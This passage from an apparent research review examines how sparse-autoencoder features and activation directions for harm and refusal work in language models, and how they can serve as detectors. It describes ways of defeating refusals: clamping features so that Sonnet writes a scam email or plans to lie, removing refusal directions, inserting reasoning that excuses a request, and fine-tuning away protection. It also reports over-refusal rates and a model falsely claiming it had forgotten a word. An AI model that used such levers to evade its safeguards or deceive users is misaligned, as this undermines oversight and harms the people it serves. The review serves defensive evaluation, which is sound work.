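It is unclear from the study whether this is feature 1M/954062. The descriptions overlap, as the last section explained, but the team left out the feature's identifier because its example texts are unpleasant, and they didn't name its dictionary. The features they list for the basketball prompt all come from the 1M dictionary, which makes the match a little more likely. We can therefore reasonably suspect that 1M/954062 supports refusals, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it.

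A link between a harm feature and refusal is unsurprising, because Templeton and colleagues studied the finished version of Sonnet, which had been trained to decline harmful requests. To refuse only some requests, a model needs an internal signal that distinguishes them from the rest, and a harm feature learned from ordinary text is an obvious candidate. Before that training, the same feature might have made the model continue a harmful text in the same vein, but this is a guess, since the study did not compare the two versions.

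### Five claims and the evidence each needs

Readers may interpret the claim that a model "has a feature for drug harm" in five ways. The table lists them and shows how much evidence the methamphetamine experiment provides for each.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence from the drug experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the subject | A signal that responds to the subject in varied wordings and stays silent on similar text about other things | Several features with fitting labels |
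| The model recognises a request as harmful | A signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject | One refused request, with no harmless counterpart |
| The model holds usable knowledge | Specific answers that an expert has marked as correct | None |
| Somebody can make the model produce harmful output | Graded outputs under hostile prompts, further training or clamping | A drug-making feature could steer the output, but nobody graded the result for accuracy |
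| The model produces harmful output in ordinary use | A rate over representative requests, with nothing altered inside the model | One refusal |

Evidence for one claim often gives little support to the others. A model that has never had safety training may continue a hateful text without any internal signal that marks the text as harmful. A model may detect that a request is harmful and refuse it, even though it has the information to answer it. It may also write confidently worded instructions that look dangerous but would fail because the information behind them is useless.

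Usable knowledge also matters more for some harms than for others. Making a drug requires correct chemistry, so an expert needs to grade the model's answers, but writing a scam email takes no expertise. With the sexual exploitation of minors, producing the material is itself the harm, which a test of factual accuracy would not measure.

Ordinary use is the only one of the five that requires estimating a rate, which takes many trials because a single refusal is compatible with almost any rate. If a model gives no harmful answer to n independent requests, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of harmful answers is roughly 3/n. After 300 clean answers, the true rate could still be about 1%.

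### Forcing a feature upward

The scam-email experiment concerns whether someone can make the model produce harmful output. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to write an email asking someone to send the user money. The unaltered model refused and described requests for money under false pretences as fraud. When they clamped feature 34M/15460472 to 10 times its maximum, the model wrote the email, citing an unexplained emergency and requesting a million dollars.

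The request was harmless, since people often ask relatives for money. The model's ordinary refusal was arguably an over-refusal, made because the request resembled a harmful one. The clamp may therefore have removed a mistaken refusal rather than defeated a safeguard against fraud. Its effect on the content is clearer, because the email's urgency and absurd sum are typical of scams and the user asked for neither. The email was a generic template that anyone could have written, so it is not evidence of dangerous knowledge.

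The team set a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, twice the top of their usual range. The output alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of that abuse, including a statement that the model should be removed from the internet. Templeton and colleagues found this unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". There may be a simpler explanation. A model generates each word based on the text so far, so the abuse already in the output may have triggered its training to reject abuse. In either case, forcing the feature did not erase the effects of safety training.

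The team says this result doesn't mean the model would say racist things when operating normally. They compare clamping the feature to forcing the model to do something it has been trained to resist strongly.

A third experiment, which used no harmful request, showed that a feature that responds to security flaws in code the model reads can also cause the model to write flawed code. With this feature, 1M/570621, set to 5 times its maximum activation, Sonnet wrote a short program that reserved too little memory for its data, while the unaltered model wrote a correct one.

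### What forcing proves

These runs show that the later layers of the model respond to the chosen direction, so the feature does more than record the subject. Templeton and colleagues point out that this needs an experiment, since a feature could respond reliably to something and have no function. The runs also show that the model can already produce this kind of text, because clamping adds no weights or training.

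Experiments that clamp a feature far above its maximum don't show how it behaves at its natural strength. Suppose a scam feature has a maximum activation of 8 and usually has an activation of 4 on a real scam email. Clamping it to 10 times its maximum sets it to 80, or 20 times its usual activation, even on tokens where it would normally be inactive.

The team suspects that it needs such high values because it changes only one feature at a time. On a real scam email, the features for urgency, money, persuasion and bank details would probably all be active together, so a single feature may need an exaggerated value to match the group's effect at ordinary strength. If so, the clamp crudely approximates a natural state. But an exaggerated value could also affect the output through routes that the feature never normally uses, and the published examples aren't enough to tell which is happening.

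Another experiment in the study shows how a clamp could cancel a refusal indirectly. One feature, 1M/80091, is active on dialogue and the idea of an assistant. When it was clamped to minus 2 times its maximum, Sonnet stopped describing itself as an AI and said it was a person. Pushing the model strongly towards the style of spam might similarly weaken the assistant role on which refusals depend, without affecting any decision about fraud. Clamping an unrelated feature to the same multiple on the same prompt would be a useful control. If the model stopped refusing then too, there would be less reason to attribute the change to the scam feature.

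The direction of the effect is also hard to predict from a feature's label. The feature for code errors that Templeton and colleagues studied acted as a signal that the code contained an error. When they clamped it to 3 times its maximum on a program without errors, the model reported an error that wasn't there instead of writing faulty code. When they clamped it to minus 5 times its maximum on a faulty program, the model gave the output that a correct version would have produced.

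By analogy, raising the general harm feature might make Sonnet refuse harmless requests instead of writing harmful text. Lowering it might make the model answer requests it now refuses. Templeton and colleagues do not report either experiment, although the two together would test the interpretation of the methamphetamine result better than attribution can.

### Turning a feature down in GPT-2

Lowering a feature tests whether the model's harmful output depends on it. In an early example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) trained SAEs on GPT-4 and on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with no safety training. They used attribution on a hand-written prompt to search a GPT-2 dictionary of 131,072 features, with 32 active at a time.

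The researchers quickly found features for profanity and for child sexual content. They write that clamping these features "appeared to have causal effect" on the text. Their only example is profanity, which became much less common when they clamped its feature to negative values. Some profanity remained where the model copied swear words from the prompt.

This evidence is anecdotal, with no counts or comparison, and mainly of historical interest. It shows that even a small, old model represented the sexual exploitation of minors distinctly enough for an SAE to find a feature for it. It doesn't show how often the model would produce such material. The copied profanity suggests that a model can produce the same harmful output without relying on the feature, which matters for later work.

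### Detoxification by steering

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (*Breaking Bad Tokens*, 2025) measured what the OpenAI team had only described. They studied GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. To find features, they ran a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through each model and kept the features that activated most strongly or on the most tokens. After checking the labels by hand, they had three to eight features per layer tested.

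They then compared two ways of turning a feature down, ablation and steering. Steering subtracts a multiple of the feature's vector from the activations x:

x′ = x − s · m · v

Here v is the feature's vector, m is its highest activation on the SAE's training data and s is a strength between 0.5 and 2.5. Suppose a profanity feature has a vector of length 1, a maximum of 4 and a current value of 2. Ablation subtracts 2, which leaves zero along the vector. Steering at strength 2.5 subtracts 10, which leaves −8. Ablation therefore measures how much the feature was contributing, while strong steering pushes the model away from the subject altogether.

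Constant steering, the simplest version, applies the subtraction to every token. Two conditional versions apply it only when a toxic feature exceeds a tenth of its maximum. One steers the whole input if any token crosses that threshold, and the other steers only the tokens that cross it.

The models continued 1,199 prompts from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings that tend to draw out toxic language. Each continuation was up to 20 tokens long, and an automatic detector scored its toxicity. A separate language model rated 250 continuations for fluency.

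| Measure | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in average toxicity score after ablation | About 0.14 | About 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Toxicity score under constant steering at strength 2.5 | Near zero (layer 5) | 0.11 |
| Fluency under constant steering | Almost all text incoherent at strength 1.5 and above | About the same as without steering |
| Largest fall on a standard benchmark at strength 2.5 | About 6% | About 2% |

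At higher strengths, steering reduced toxicity by up to 20% more than competing methods, which included prompting and further training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. Ablation did worse than the best competing method on both models.

At the clamping strengths that brought GPT-2's toxicity score near zero, the model wrote almost nothing coherent, and incoherent text rarely contains a recognisable insult. Clamping an unrelated feature might also lower the score if it damaged the text as badly. The Gemma result is stronger evidence that the features affect toxic output in particular, because toxicity fell while the text stayed readable.

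Goyal and colleagues conclude from the stable benchmark scores that steering preserves the models' knowledge, and they attribute GPT-2's incoherence to trouble choosing replacement words. The benchmarks are a weak test of this conclusion because they mostly require choosing between given answers, so a model can keep its score even if it can no longer write a coherent sentence. GPT-2 Small also scores close to chance on several of them, so its scores have little room to fall.

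The conditional versions come closer to testing the features' normal role because they act only when a feature is already active. On GPT-2, they kept more of the text at least partly fluent, but steering single tokens reduced toxicity by 0.05 to 0.12 less than steering whole inputs did. On Gemma, both conditional versions reduced toxicity nearly as much as constant steering. Much of Gemma's toxic output on these prompts therefore seems to involve the chosen features, while more of GPT-2's seems to arise at tokens where those features are below the threshold.

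The researchers can't say why the two models differ so much in fluency. Gemma is larger and may tolerate the disturbance better, but its SAE also uses a different activation rule, and the experiment didn't test these differences separately. The results also cover only English profanity and insults. A single direction can plausibly control toxic language because it is a matter of word choice, but advice on fraud or drugs may depend on many features across a long answer.

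### Steering results from 2026

In trials on Qwen, Weng and colleagues (revised 2026) pushed features in the harmful direction. Amplifying the pornography feature made unsafe answers much more common, but the model still gave some with the feature switched off, so the feature is not required for such output.

For abusive queries in English, their profanity feature seems to almost fully control whether the model answers unsafely, since changing it raised unsafe answers from none to nearly all. Neither result gives the rate of unsafe answers in ordinary use, because both compare altered states of the model. That rate has to be measured with the feature left alone.

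These counts are more informative than single examples such as the scam email because they measure how often the effect occurs. Testers should also measure general ability in the same runs, since amplifying the pornography feature damaged it. A model that has lost much of its knowledge may give more unsafe answers because its safety training has stopped working, even if the feature has no specific link to the harm.

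### Knowledge can survive when the output changes

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether steering removes what a model knows about toxic language. They asked Gemma-2-2B-it, the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, about the history of particular swear words and why slurs are harmful. They compared its answers with and without token-level steering at strengths 1 and 2.

The steered model gave much the same explanations but censored or altered some of the offensive words. The researchers regard this as the ideal outcome, since people have good reasons to ask about abusive language. They judged the answers by reading them, so the finding is qualitative.

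The same result is a warning for safety testers. If the subject were drug synthesis, a steered model might avoid the usual names and still describe the process. A test that searched for those names would show an improvement even though the usable knowledge was still there. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model explaining at length why slurs are harmful would strongly activate a feature for slurs without producing anything abusive.

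### Does a feature's existence reveal danger?

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They argue that the existence of harm-related features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. Any varied training text will include crime and betrayal, and researchers already knew that models can behave badly after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat their safeguards. They consider it more useful to ask when the features are active.

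The experiments on deception in *Scaling Monosemanticity* illustrate the distinction. Several features respond to texts about people deceiving others, which shows only that the model represents the subject. Clamping a feature for secrecy to 5 times its maximum made Sonnet plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user, so someone with access to its internals could induce deception. In another experiment, the unaltered model was asked to forget a word and claimed that it had, although its design doesn't allow this. Clamping a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum made it repeat the word and explain that it couldn't forget it.

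The false claim was visible in the output, so nobody needed a feature to detect it. Calling it a lie would require more evidence, because the model may simply have described itself wrongly. The feature provided a possible explanation for the claim and a way to change the answer.

Even strong activity on a harmless prompt can mislead. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions such as how it was doing, the most active features included one for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They had filtered out features also active on a question about the weather. They warn that this result doesn't imply malicious goals, since the model might use such a feature when explaining that it is trained to be harmless. The methamphetamine case supports this caution, because the feature was active while the model was refusing.

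Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has usable knowledge about biological weapons. Suppose also that 99% of models with this knowledge have a general feature for the subject, and so do 95% of models without it. Finding the feature then raises the tester's estimate to only 10.4%, because nearly every model has it.

The team's warning applies much less to a narrow technical feature with a well-tested label than to a broad one such as 1M/954062. Suppose a feature for one specialised laboratory step appears in 60% of models that have the knowledge and 10% of those that don't. A tester who initially sees a 10% chance that a model has the knowledge would raise that estimate to 40% after finding the feature, or lower it to about 5% after searching and not finding it. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Finding the feature would give the tester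 a reason to check the model's knowledge but wouldn't prove that the model has it.

Someone who can edit the model may also be able to make it produce more abuse by reversing the sign of a direction that suppresses it. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own vectors. Only the developer or someone who steals the weights can do this to a closed model such as Sonnet, but anyone who downloads an open model can do it.

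Templeton and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that suppressing or activating the right features might give high assurance that Claude will not help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Later experiments show how hard that would be. GPT-2 still copied profanity from the prompt with the feature suppressed, and Qwen still gave unsafe answers with its pornography feature switched off. When Goyal and colleagues used a Gemma dictionary four times as large, the best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than with the smaller dictionary, because toxicity was now split among several narrower features. Steering with the sum of all the toxic features' vectors reduced the gap to 0.01. A developer seeking assurance about weapons would likewise have to suppress the whole group of related features, then test the altered model on prompts that weren't used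 to choose them.

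## Does the model separate recognising harm from refusing?

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused. The output looks the same either way. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, concludes that refusal rates can't distinguish these two failures, and its researchers withdrew their own attempt to distinguish them with a probe. In the methamphetamine case, it is similarly unclear what the harm feature represents.

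In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in open chat models. Removing it from the activations made a model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later work often assumed that this direction also represented harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that the model has a separate harmfulness direction.

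### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues studied three open chat models, Meta's Llama 2 Chat 7B and Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2 Instruct 7B. These models receive each request inside a template, which adds a few special tokens after the user's last word to mark where the reply begins. The team compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template. Both positions can draw on the whole request, but the models refused 96% to 100% of a set of harmful requests with the template's closing tokens and only 59% to 85% without them, which suggests that much of the refusal forms at those tokens.

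The harmful requests came from three public collections, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench. The team needed Sorry-Bench because the models refused almost everything in the other two. Ordinary harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. For over-refusal, the team used XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words. Llama 3, for example, refused to suggest the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

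Harm and refusal usually go together, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it accepts and harmless ones it refuses. At each layer, the team averaged the activations of correctly refused harmful requests to get one centre, μᴴ, and those of correctly accepted harmless requests to get another, μᴬ. They then scored the activations h of each mistaken case by

s = cos(h, μᴴ) − cos(h, μᴬ)

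A positive score means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful ones. Suppose their centre is (1, 0), the other centre is (0, 1), and a harmful request that the model accepted has activations (4, 3) at the end of the instruction. Its cosine similarities to the centres are 0.8 and 0.6, so s = 0.2 and the request counts as harmful. If its activations at the end of the template are (3, 4) and the centres there are the same, then s = −0.2 and it counts as acceptable at that position.

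The average scores followed this pattern in all three models:

| Position | Harmful requests the model accepted | Harmless requests the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| End of the instruction | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| End of the template | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations group mainly by whether the request is harmful at the end of the instruction, and mainly by whether the model will refuse it at the end of the chat template. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. Harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused both grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction in every model, but not at any of the neighbouring tokens tested.

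The end of the template still carries information about harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the last prompt token to distinguish ten categories of harm, using only harmful prompts. Its AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random prompt from a category above a random prompt from outside that category, ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. Zhao's clustering result therefore shows which property most affects the distances between activations at each position, but the other property may still be readable there.

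### Reply inversion

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the average on refused requests minus the average on accepted ones, at the end of the template. On Llama 2, the two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

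Two nearly perpendicular directions can have the same effect. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals in the other two models. Counting refusals can't show whether a direction works by making the request seem harmful or by triggering the words of a refusal.

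To separate recognising harm from refusing, the team used a task they call reply inversion. They put the request inside a question that asks whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises more harm should give the agreeable answer, "Certainly", while one that is only pushed towards refusing should say "No".

Qwen2 normally answered "No" on harmless requests and "Certainly" on harmful ones. Adding the harmfulness direction on harmless requests shifted its answers to "Certainly", and subtracting it on harmful requests shifted them to "No". Doing the same with the refusal direction produced neither shift. The other models gave similar results with slightly different questions.

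This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the activations directly and kept the question the same. If both directions carried the same signal, adding either should move the answer the same way. The most informative result is that the model tended to answer "Certainly" when they subtracted the refusal direction on a harmless request. If that direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made the request seem even safer and left the answer at "No".

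The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all the input tokens because it had almost no effect otherwise, so the interventions differ in location as well as direction. Second, "No" is both a verdict on the request and a word that often begins a refusal, so the refusal direction could affect the choice of word strongly enough to hide a smaller effect on the verdict. The results are evidence that the two directions differ, but they don't prove that the refusal direction contains nothing about harm.

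A later replication, Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), had mixed results. It found that the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies on Qwen2.5 14B and 23% on Llama 3.1 8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which compared the direction with random ones of the same size, it reversed no replies and pushed the model towards calling requests safe.

### Drugs, fraud and sexual content

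Zhao and colleagues also computed separate directions for each category in CatQA, a public set of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The models therefore seem to represent harms in partly different ways but refuse them in much the same way.

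A reply-inversion test on requests from the hate category supports this. When the team subtracted that category's harmfulness direction, Qwen2 answered "No" to 100% of the requests at the best layer. The direction for adult content also reached 100%, but the one for political campaigning reached only 32%, and the average of all the categories' directions reached 52%.

None of these directions is specific to the three harms in the label of 1M/954062. CatQA puts drugs under illegal activity, with weapons, human trafficking, cybercrime and theft. Its fraud category includes phishing, identity theft and counterfeiting. It puts the sexual exploitation of minors under child abuse, along with neglect and physical abuse. Adult content is a separate category, so a direction for it might not respond to the sexual exploitation of minors.

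Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, asked what remains of a category's direction without the part it shares with other harms. They used 100 pairs of prompts per category, in which a harmful and a harmless prompt matched closely in topic and sentence form. This makes the resulting direction less likely to detect only the topic. They then removed from each category vector v its projection onto the general harmfulness direction g, a vector of length 1:

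r = v − (v · g) g

For instance, if g is (1, 0) and the vector for fraud is (3, 1), the remainder r is (0, 1). The team added these remainders to harmless requests in versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters and repeated the reply-inversion test.

The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence most often made the models judge harmless requests harmful. Those for child abuse and illegal activity had smaller effects, and the one for fraud had little or none. The 11 categories ranked nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. These models may therefore represent the harmfulness of fraud mostly in the general direction, and its subject matter in the remainder. A detector built on that remainder might respond to an honest question about tax refunds as readily as to a request for help with fraud.

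Park and colleagues also found that the relationship between recognition and refusal can differ by category. On Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by only 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. This is good evidence against the idea that the model measures harm on a single scale and refuses everything above a certain level.

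Refusal directions may differ more in how they make a model word its refusals than in how often they make it refuse. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes earlier work on eleven categories in two models, where the directions for different categories caused similar rates of refusal but differently worded replies. The paper's own experiment used questions about Gemma 2 9B that the model already refused to answer. When the researchers added the refusal direction for harmful content, the model still refused, but in the language it would use for harmful content.

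### When models accept harmful requests

In Llama 2, many harmful requests that the model accepted still had a positive harmfulness score, measured at the end of the instruction and averaged over all layers. Harmless requests that it refused had clearly negative scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that refusal generally goes with harmfulness, but that the model sometimes represents the level of harm correctly and still makes the wrong decision. The refusals of harmless requests fit an earlier hypothesis that surface features, such as an alarming word, can trigger a refusal on their own.

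Two studies disagree about over-refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that steering against one refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But in its plots, over-refused prompts lie among the accepted ones, whereas Zhao's team found them among the refused ones at the end of the template. The studies may have used different layers or prompts, or some over-refusals may not depend on the main refusal direction.

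Attacks on a model's safeguards can affect either signal or both. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high, while persuasive rewording sometimes turned the harmfulness score negative. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined three types of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. One suppressed the refusal direction, another suppressed the harmfulness direction, and the third suppressed both. In two of the three, the harmfulness signal became strong once the model had started writing its answer, when it was usually too late for the model to refuse.

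Chua and colleagues then trained the model to activate both directions together on harmful requests. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9%, and over-refusal on XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. This suggests that a gap between the signals contributes to both types of mistake, although the training also taught refusal directly. Further training on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection.

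Zhao's team trained models to accept harmful requests, using between 50 and 400 requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. This doesn't show that harm is represented more deeply than refusal, because the refusal direction also survived the training, and adding it still produced refusals only slightly less effectively. The training also corrected only errors in the models' answers, which put little pressure on the models to change how they processed the requests.

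### Latent Guard against Llama Guard

If the harmfulness score stays accurate even when the model wrongly refuses or complies, it could serve as a detector. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It takes the score s at the end of the instruction, averages it over all layers, and classifies the request as harmful if the average is above zero. The model already computes the activations used for the score, so the check needs no second model.

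The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The test prompts were ones on which each chat model had made a mistake. The table gives the percentage that each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the model accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
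| Harmless requests the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Attacks with added text | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Attacks with persuasive rewording | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Attacks with ready-made templates | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. But it classified as harmless more than 40% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 accepted (top row). Either the models often didn't recognise the harm, or they did and the score failed to detect it.

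The results were worse on text from other sources. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the Qwen2 version caught 34.0% of unsafe messages and the Llama 3 version caught 31.7%, while Llama Guard caught 47.2%. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% but also flagged about 65% of the safe messages.

A second collection, from OpenAI, includes sexual content about minors. Llama Guard detected 94.2% of it, but the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions of Latent Guard detected only 20.0% and 27.1%. After the team added a few examples from the same domain, such as 50 of sexual content, these figures rose to 94.1% and 96.4%. Scores for hate and violence also rose steeply. If the same 50 examples were used for every category, the gains may have come more from learning the style of the texts, or from a shift in the detector's boundary, than from learning about any one harm. The published comparison covers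 only the unsafe categories, so it doesn't show how many harmless texts the updated version would flag.

### Circuits from harm to refusal

Finding separate directions for harm and refusal does not explain how recognising harm leads to refusing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They replaced the model's neurons with 30 million learned features and drew attribution graphs, which map how active features influence one another and the next word. They tested the graphs by suppressing groups of features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

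In one case, the user asked for an advertisement for cleaning with two household products that release a toxic gas when mixed. Claude would write one for either product alone but refused to write one for the two together. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so the team traced what influenced that word. They also examined the connections between features in general and built graphs for 200 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench.

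They found features for particular dangers, which are mostly active on ordinary text such as web pages. These feed more general "harmful request" features, which are active on many kinds of harmful requests to an assistant. The general features then feed refusal features. The team suggests that a model learns about separate harms from its initial training text, and that later training connects them to the general features and then to refusal. In support, they report that dictionaries trained only on text like that used in initial training contained very few refusal features.

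By the same reasoning, feature 1M/954062 is more likely to represent harm than refusal, since its dictionary also came from general text. It could still contribute to refusals through later features.

Reblitz-Richardson found partial support for this account in OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction that separated the same prompts before chat training. By contrast, the model's representation of moral content had almost fully formed by the end of its initial training.

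He then swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests to see what refusal depends on. As the swap included more moral content, its effect on OLMo's moral judgement rose to 66% of the effect of a full swap. Its effect on refusal stayed at about 24%, close to the effect of swapping the harmfulness direction alone. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm. On Llama 3.1, swapping the wider moral content affected refusal about as much as judgement (85% and 79%), so what refusal depends on varies between models. The OLMo result is uncertain because the model refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in one test.

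Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a refusal that doesn't fit the simple path from recognising harm to refusing. Haiku answered a question about how to detect a bomb, but when the user put spaces between the letters of "bomb", it refused as if the user had asked how to make one. In the graph for a similar harmful request, the team found no active feature specific to making bombs, and much of the influence came from parts of the computation that their features didn't capture. They suspect that the spelling resembled attacks the model had learned to refuse, but found no direct evidence for this.

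The same update shows that the example texts published with a feature can mislead. One feature's examples came from a narrow public dataset and suggested that the feature was about making bombs, but it was also active on usernames and code containing the word "bomb". Anthropic asks readers to treat these findings as preliminary, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The circuit work shows that a path from specific harms to refusal exists in some cases, but it doesn't show that most refusals use that path.

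### Is a direction a belief?

Zhao and colleagues call the averaged harmfulness score the model's "belief". The term has some support because the direction changes the model's answer to a direct question about harm, and the score can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. A feature that merely correlated with harmful wording might have neither property.

Latent Guard's results on sexual content about minors are a strong reason not to call the detector's score a belief of the model. After the team added examples to the detector, the Qwen2 version detected 94% of the texts, up from 20%, although Qwen2 itself had not changed. The score measures how similar a request is to examples the researchers chose, so it depends partly on their choice. A low score may mean that the model does not represent the text as harmful, or that the text is unlike the examples.

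"Harmfulness reading" would be a more accurate name. To justify the word "belief", researchers would need to show that the same direction works across topics, languages and styles of text, and that it affects the model's answers more than random directions of equal size. The control that failed on Llama 3.1 suggests that this isn't true of every model.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Zhao's team studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and warned that larger ones might differ. The geometric result has held up fairly well since then. Chua and colleagues found distinct directions for harm and refusal in five model families and extended their analysis to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. In the larger Llama, the separation was clearest at about the same relative depth as in the 8B version. The two directions in Llama 3.1 8B nearly coincide around layer 12 and diverge only in the late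 layers, so a tester who measured them around layer 12 would find a single signal.

Reblitz-Richardson found separate signals for harm and refusal in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The two signals had a cosine similarity of 0.16. The model's decision about whether to refuse could still change during the reasoning. It refused all seven harmless requests when he inserted reasoning that described them as suspect, and it accepted six out of ten harmful requests when the inserted reasoning excused them.

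*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) examined six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. A probe could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only at the start of the answer. In these models, the template ends before the reasoning begins, so a refusal reading taken at the end of the template may miss the eventual decision. Testers would also need to take a reading at the start of the answer.

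There is less evidence from closed models. The circuit work covers Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, and uses a different method, so it doesn't test Zhao's two directions. The developers of closed models could run reply inversion on them with a few hundred labelled requests.

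## How well do internal signals detect harmful requests?

Developers can detect a harmful request by training a probe on the activations of the model that receives it, training a classifier on the strengths of SAE features, or having a separate model read the text. In two studies from 2025, simple probes beat classifiers built on SAE features, and in 2026 researchers at Google and Anthropic reported probes that come close to much larger text classifiers while using a tiny fraction of the compute. False alarms are a harder problem, because harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

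### Training data and running costs

A probe needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, and developers have to train a new one for each model. A classifier on SAE features has the same requirements and also needs an SAE. A separate text model is more flexible because developers can give an existing model written instructions without examples, or fine-tune it on labelled ones, and then use it to guard any other model.

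A linear probe takes orders of magnitude less computation than a separate text classifier. The guarded model has already computed its activations, so a probe at one layer of a model with 4,096 dimensions adds only about 8,000 operations per token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that reading all the layers of a 46-layer model of that width takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a text classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

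SAE classifiers need an intermediate amount of compute. Encoding 4,096 activations into 131,072 features takes about 1.1 billion operations per token. A classifier that uses only 20 features can skip most of that computation if the SAE uses a ReLU, because each feature's strength can then be computed separately. A TopK SAE has to compute every feature to find the strongest ones.

### SAE features against simple probes

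Researchers had good reason to expect SAE features to help. A probe trained on raw activations can learn incidental patterns in its training examples, such as their punctuation. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should learn fewer of these patterns and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each prompt and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. To build a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a linear classifier to them.

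Their main comparison imitates the choice a practitioner would face. For each task, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the raw activations, picked the one with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the selection to see whether the test scores would rise. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly.

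The team then tested harder conditions where SAE features might have an advantage. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

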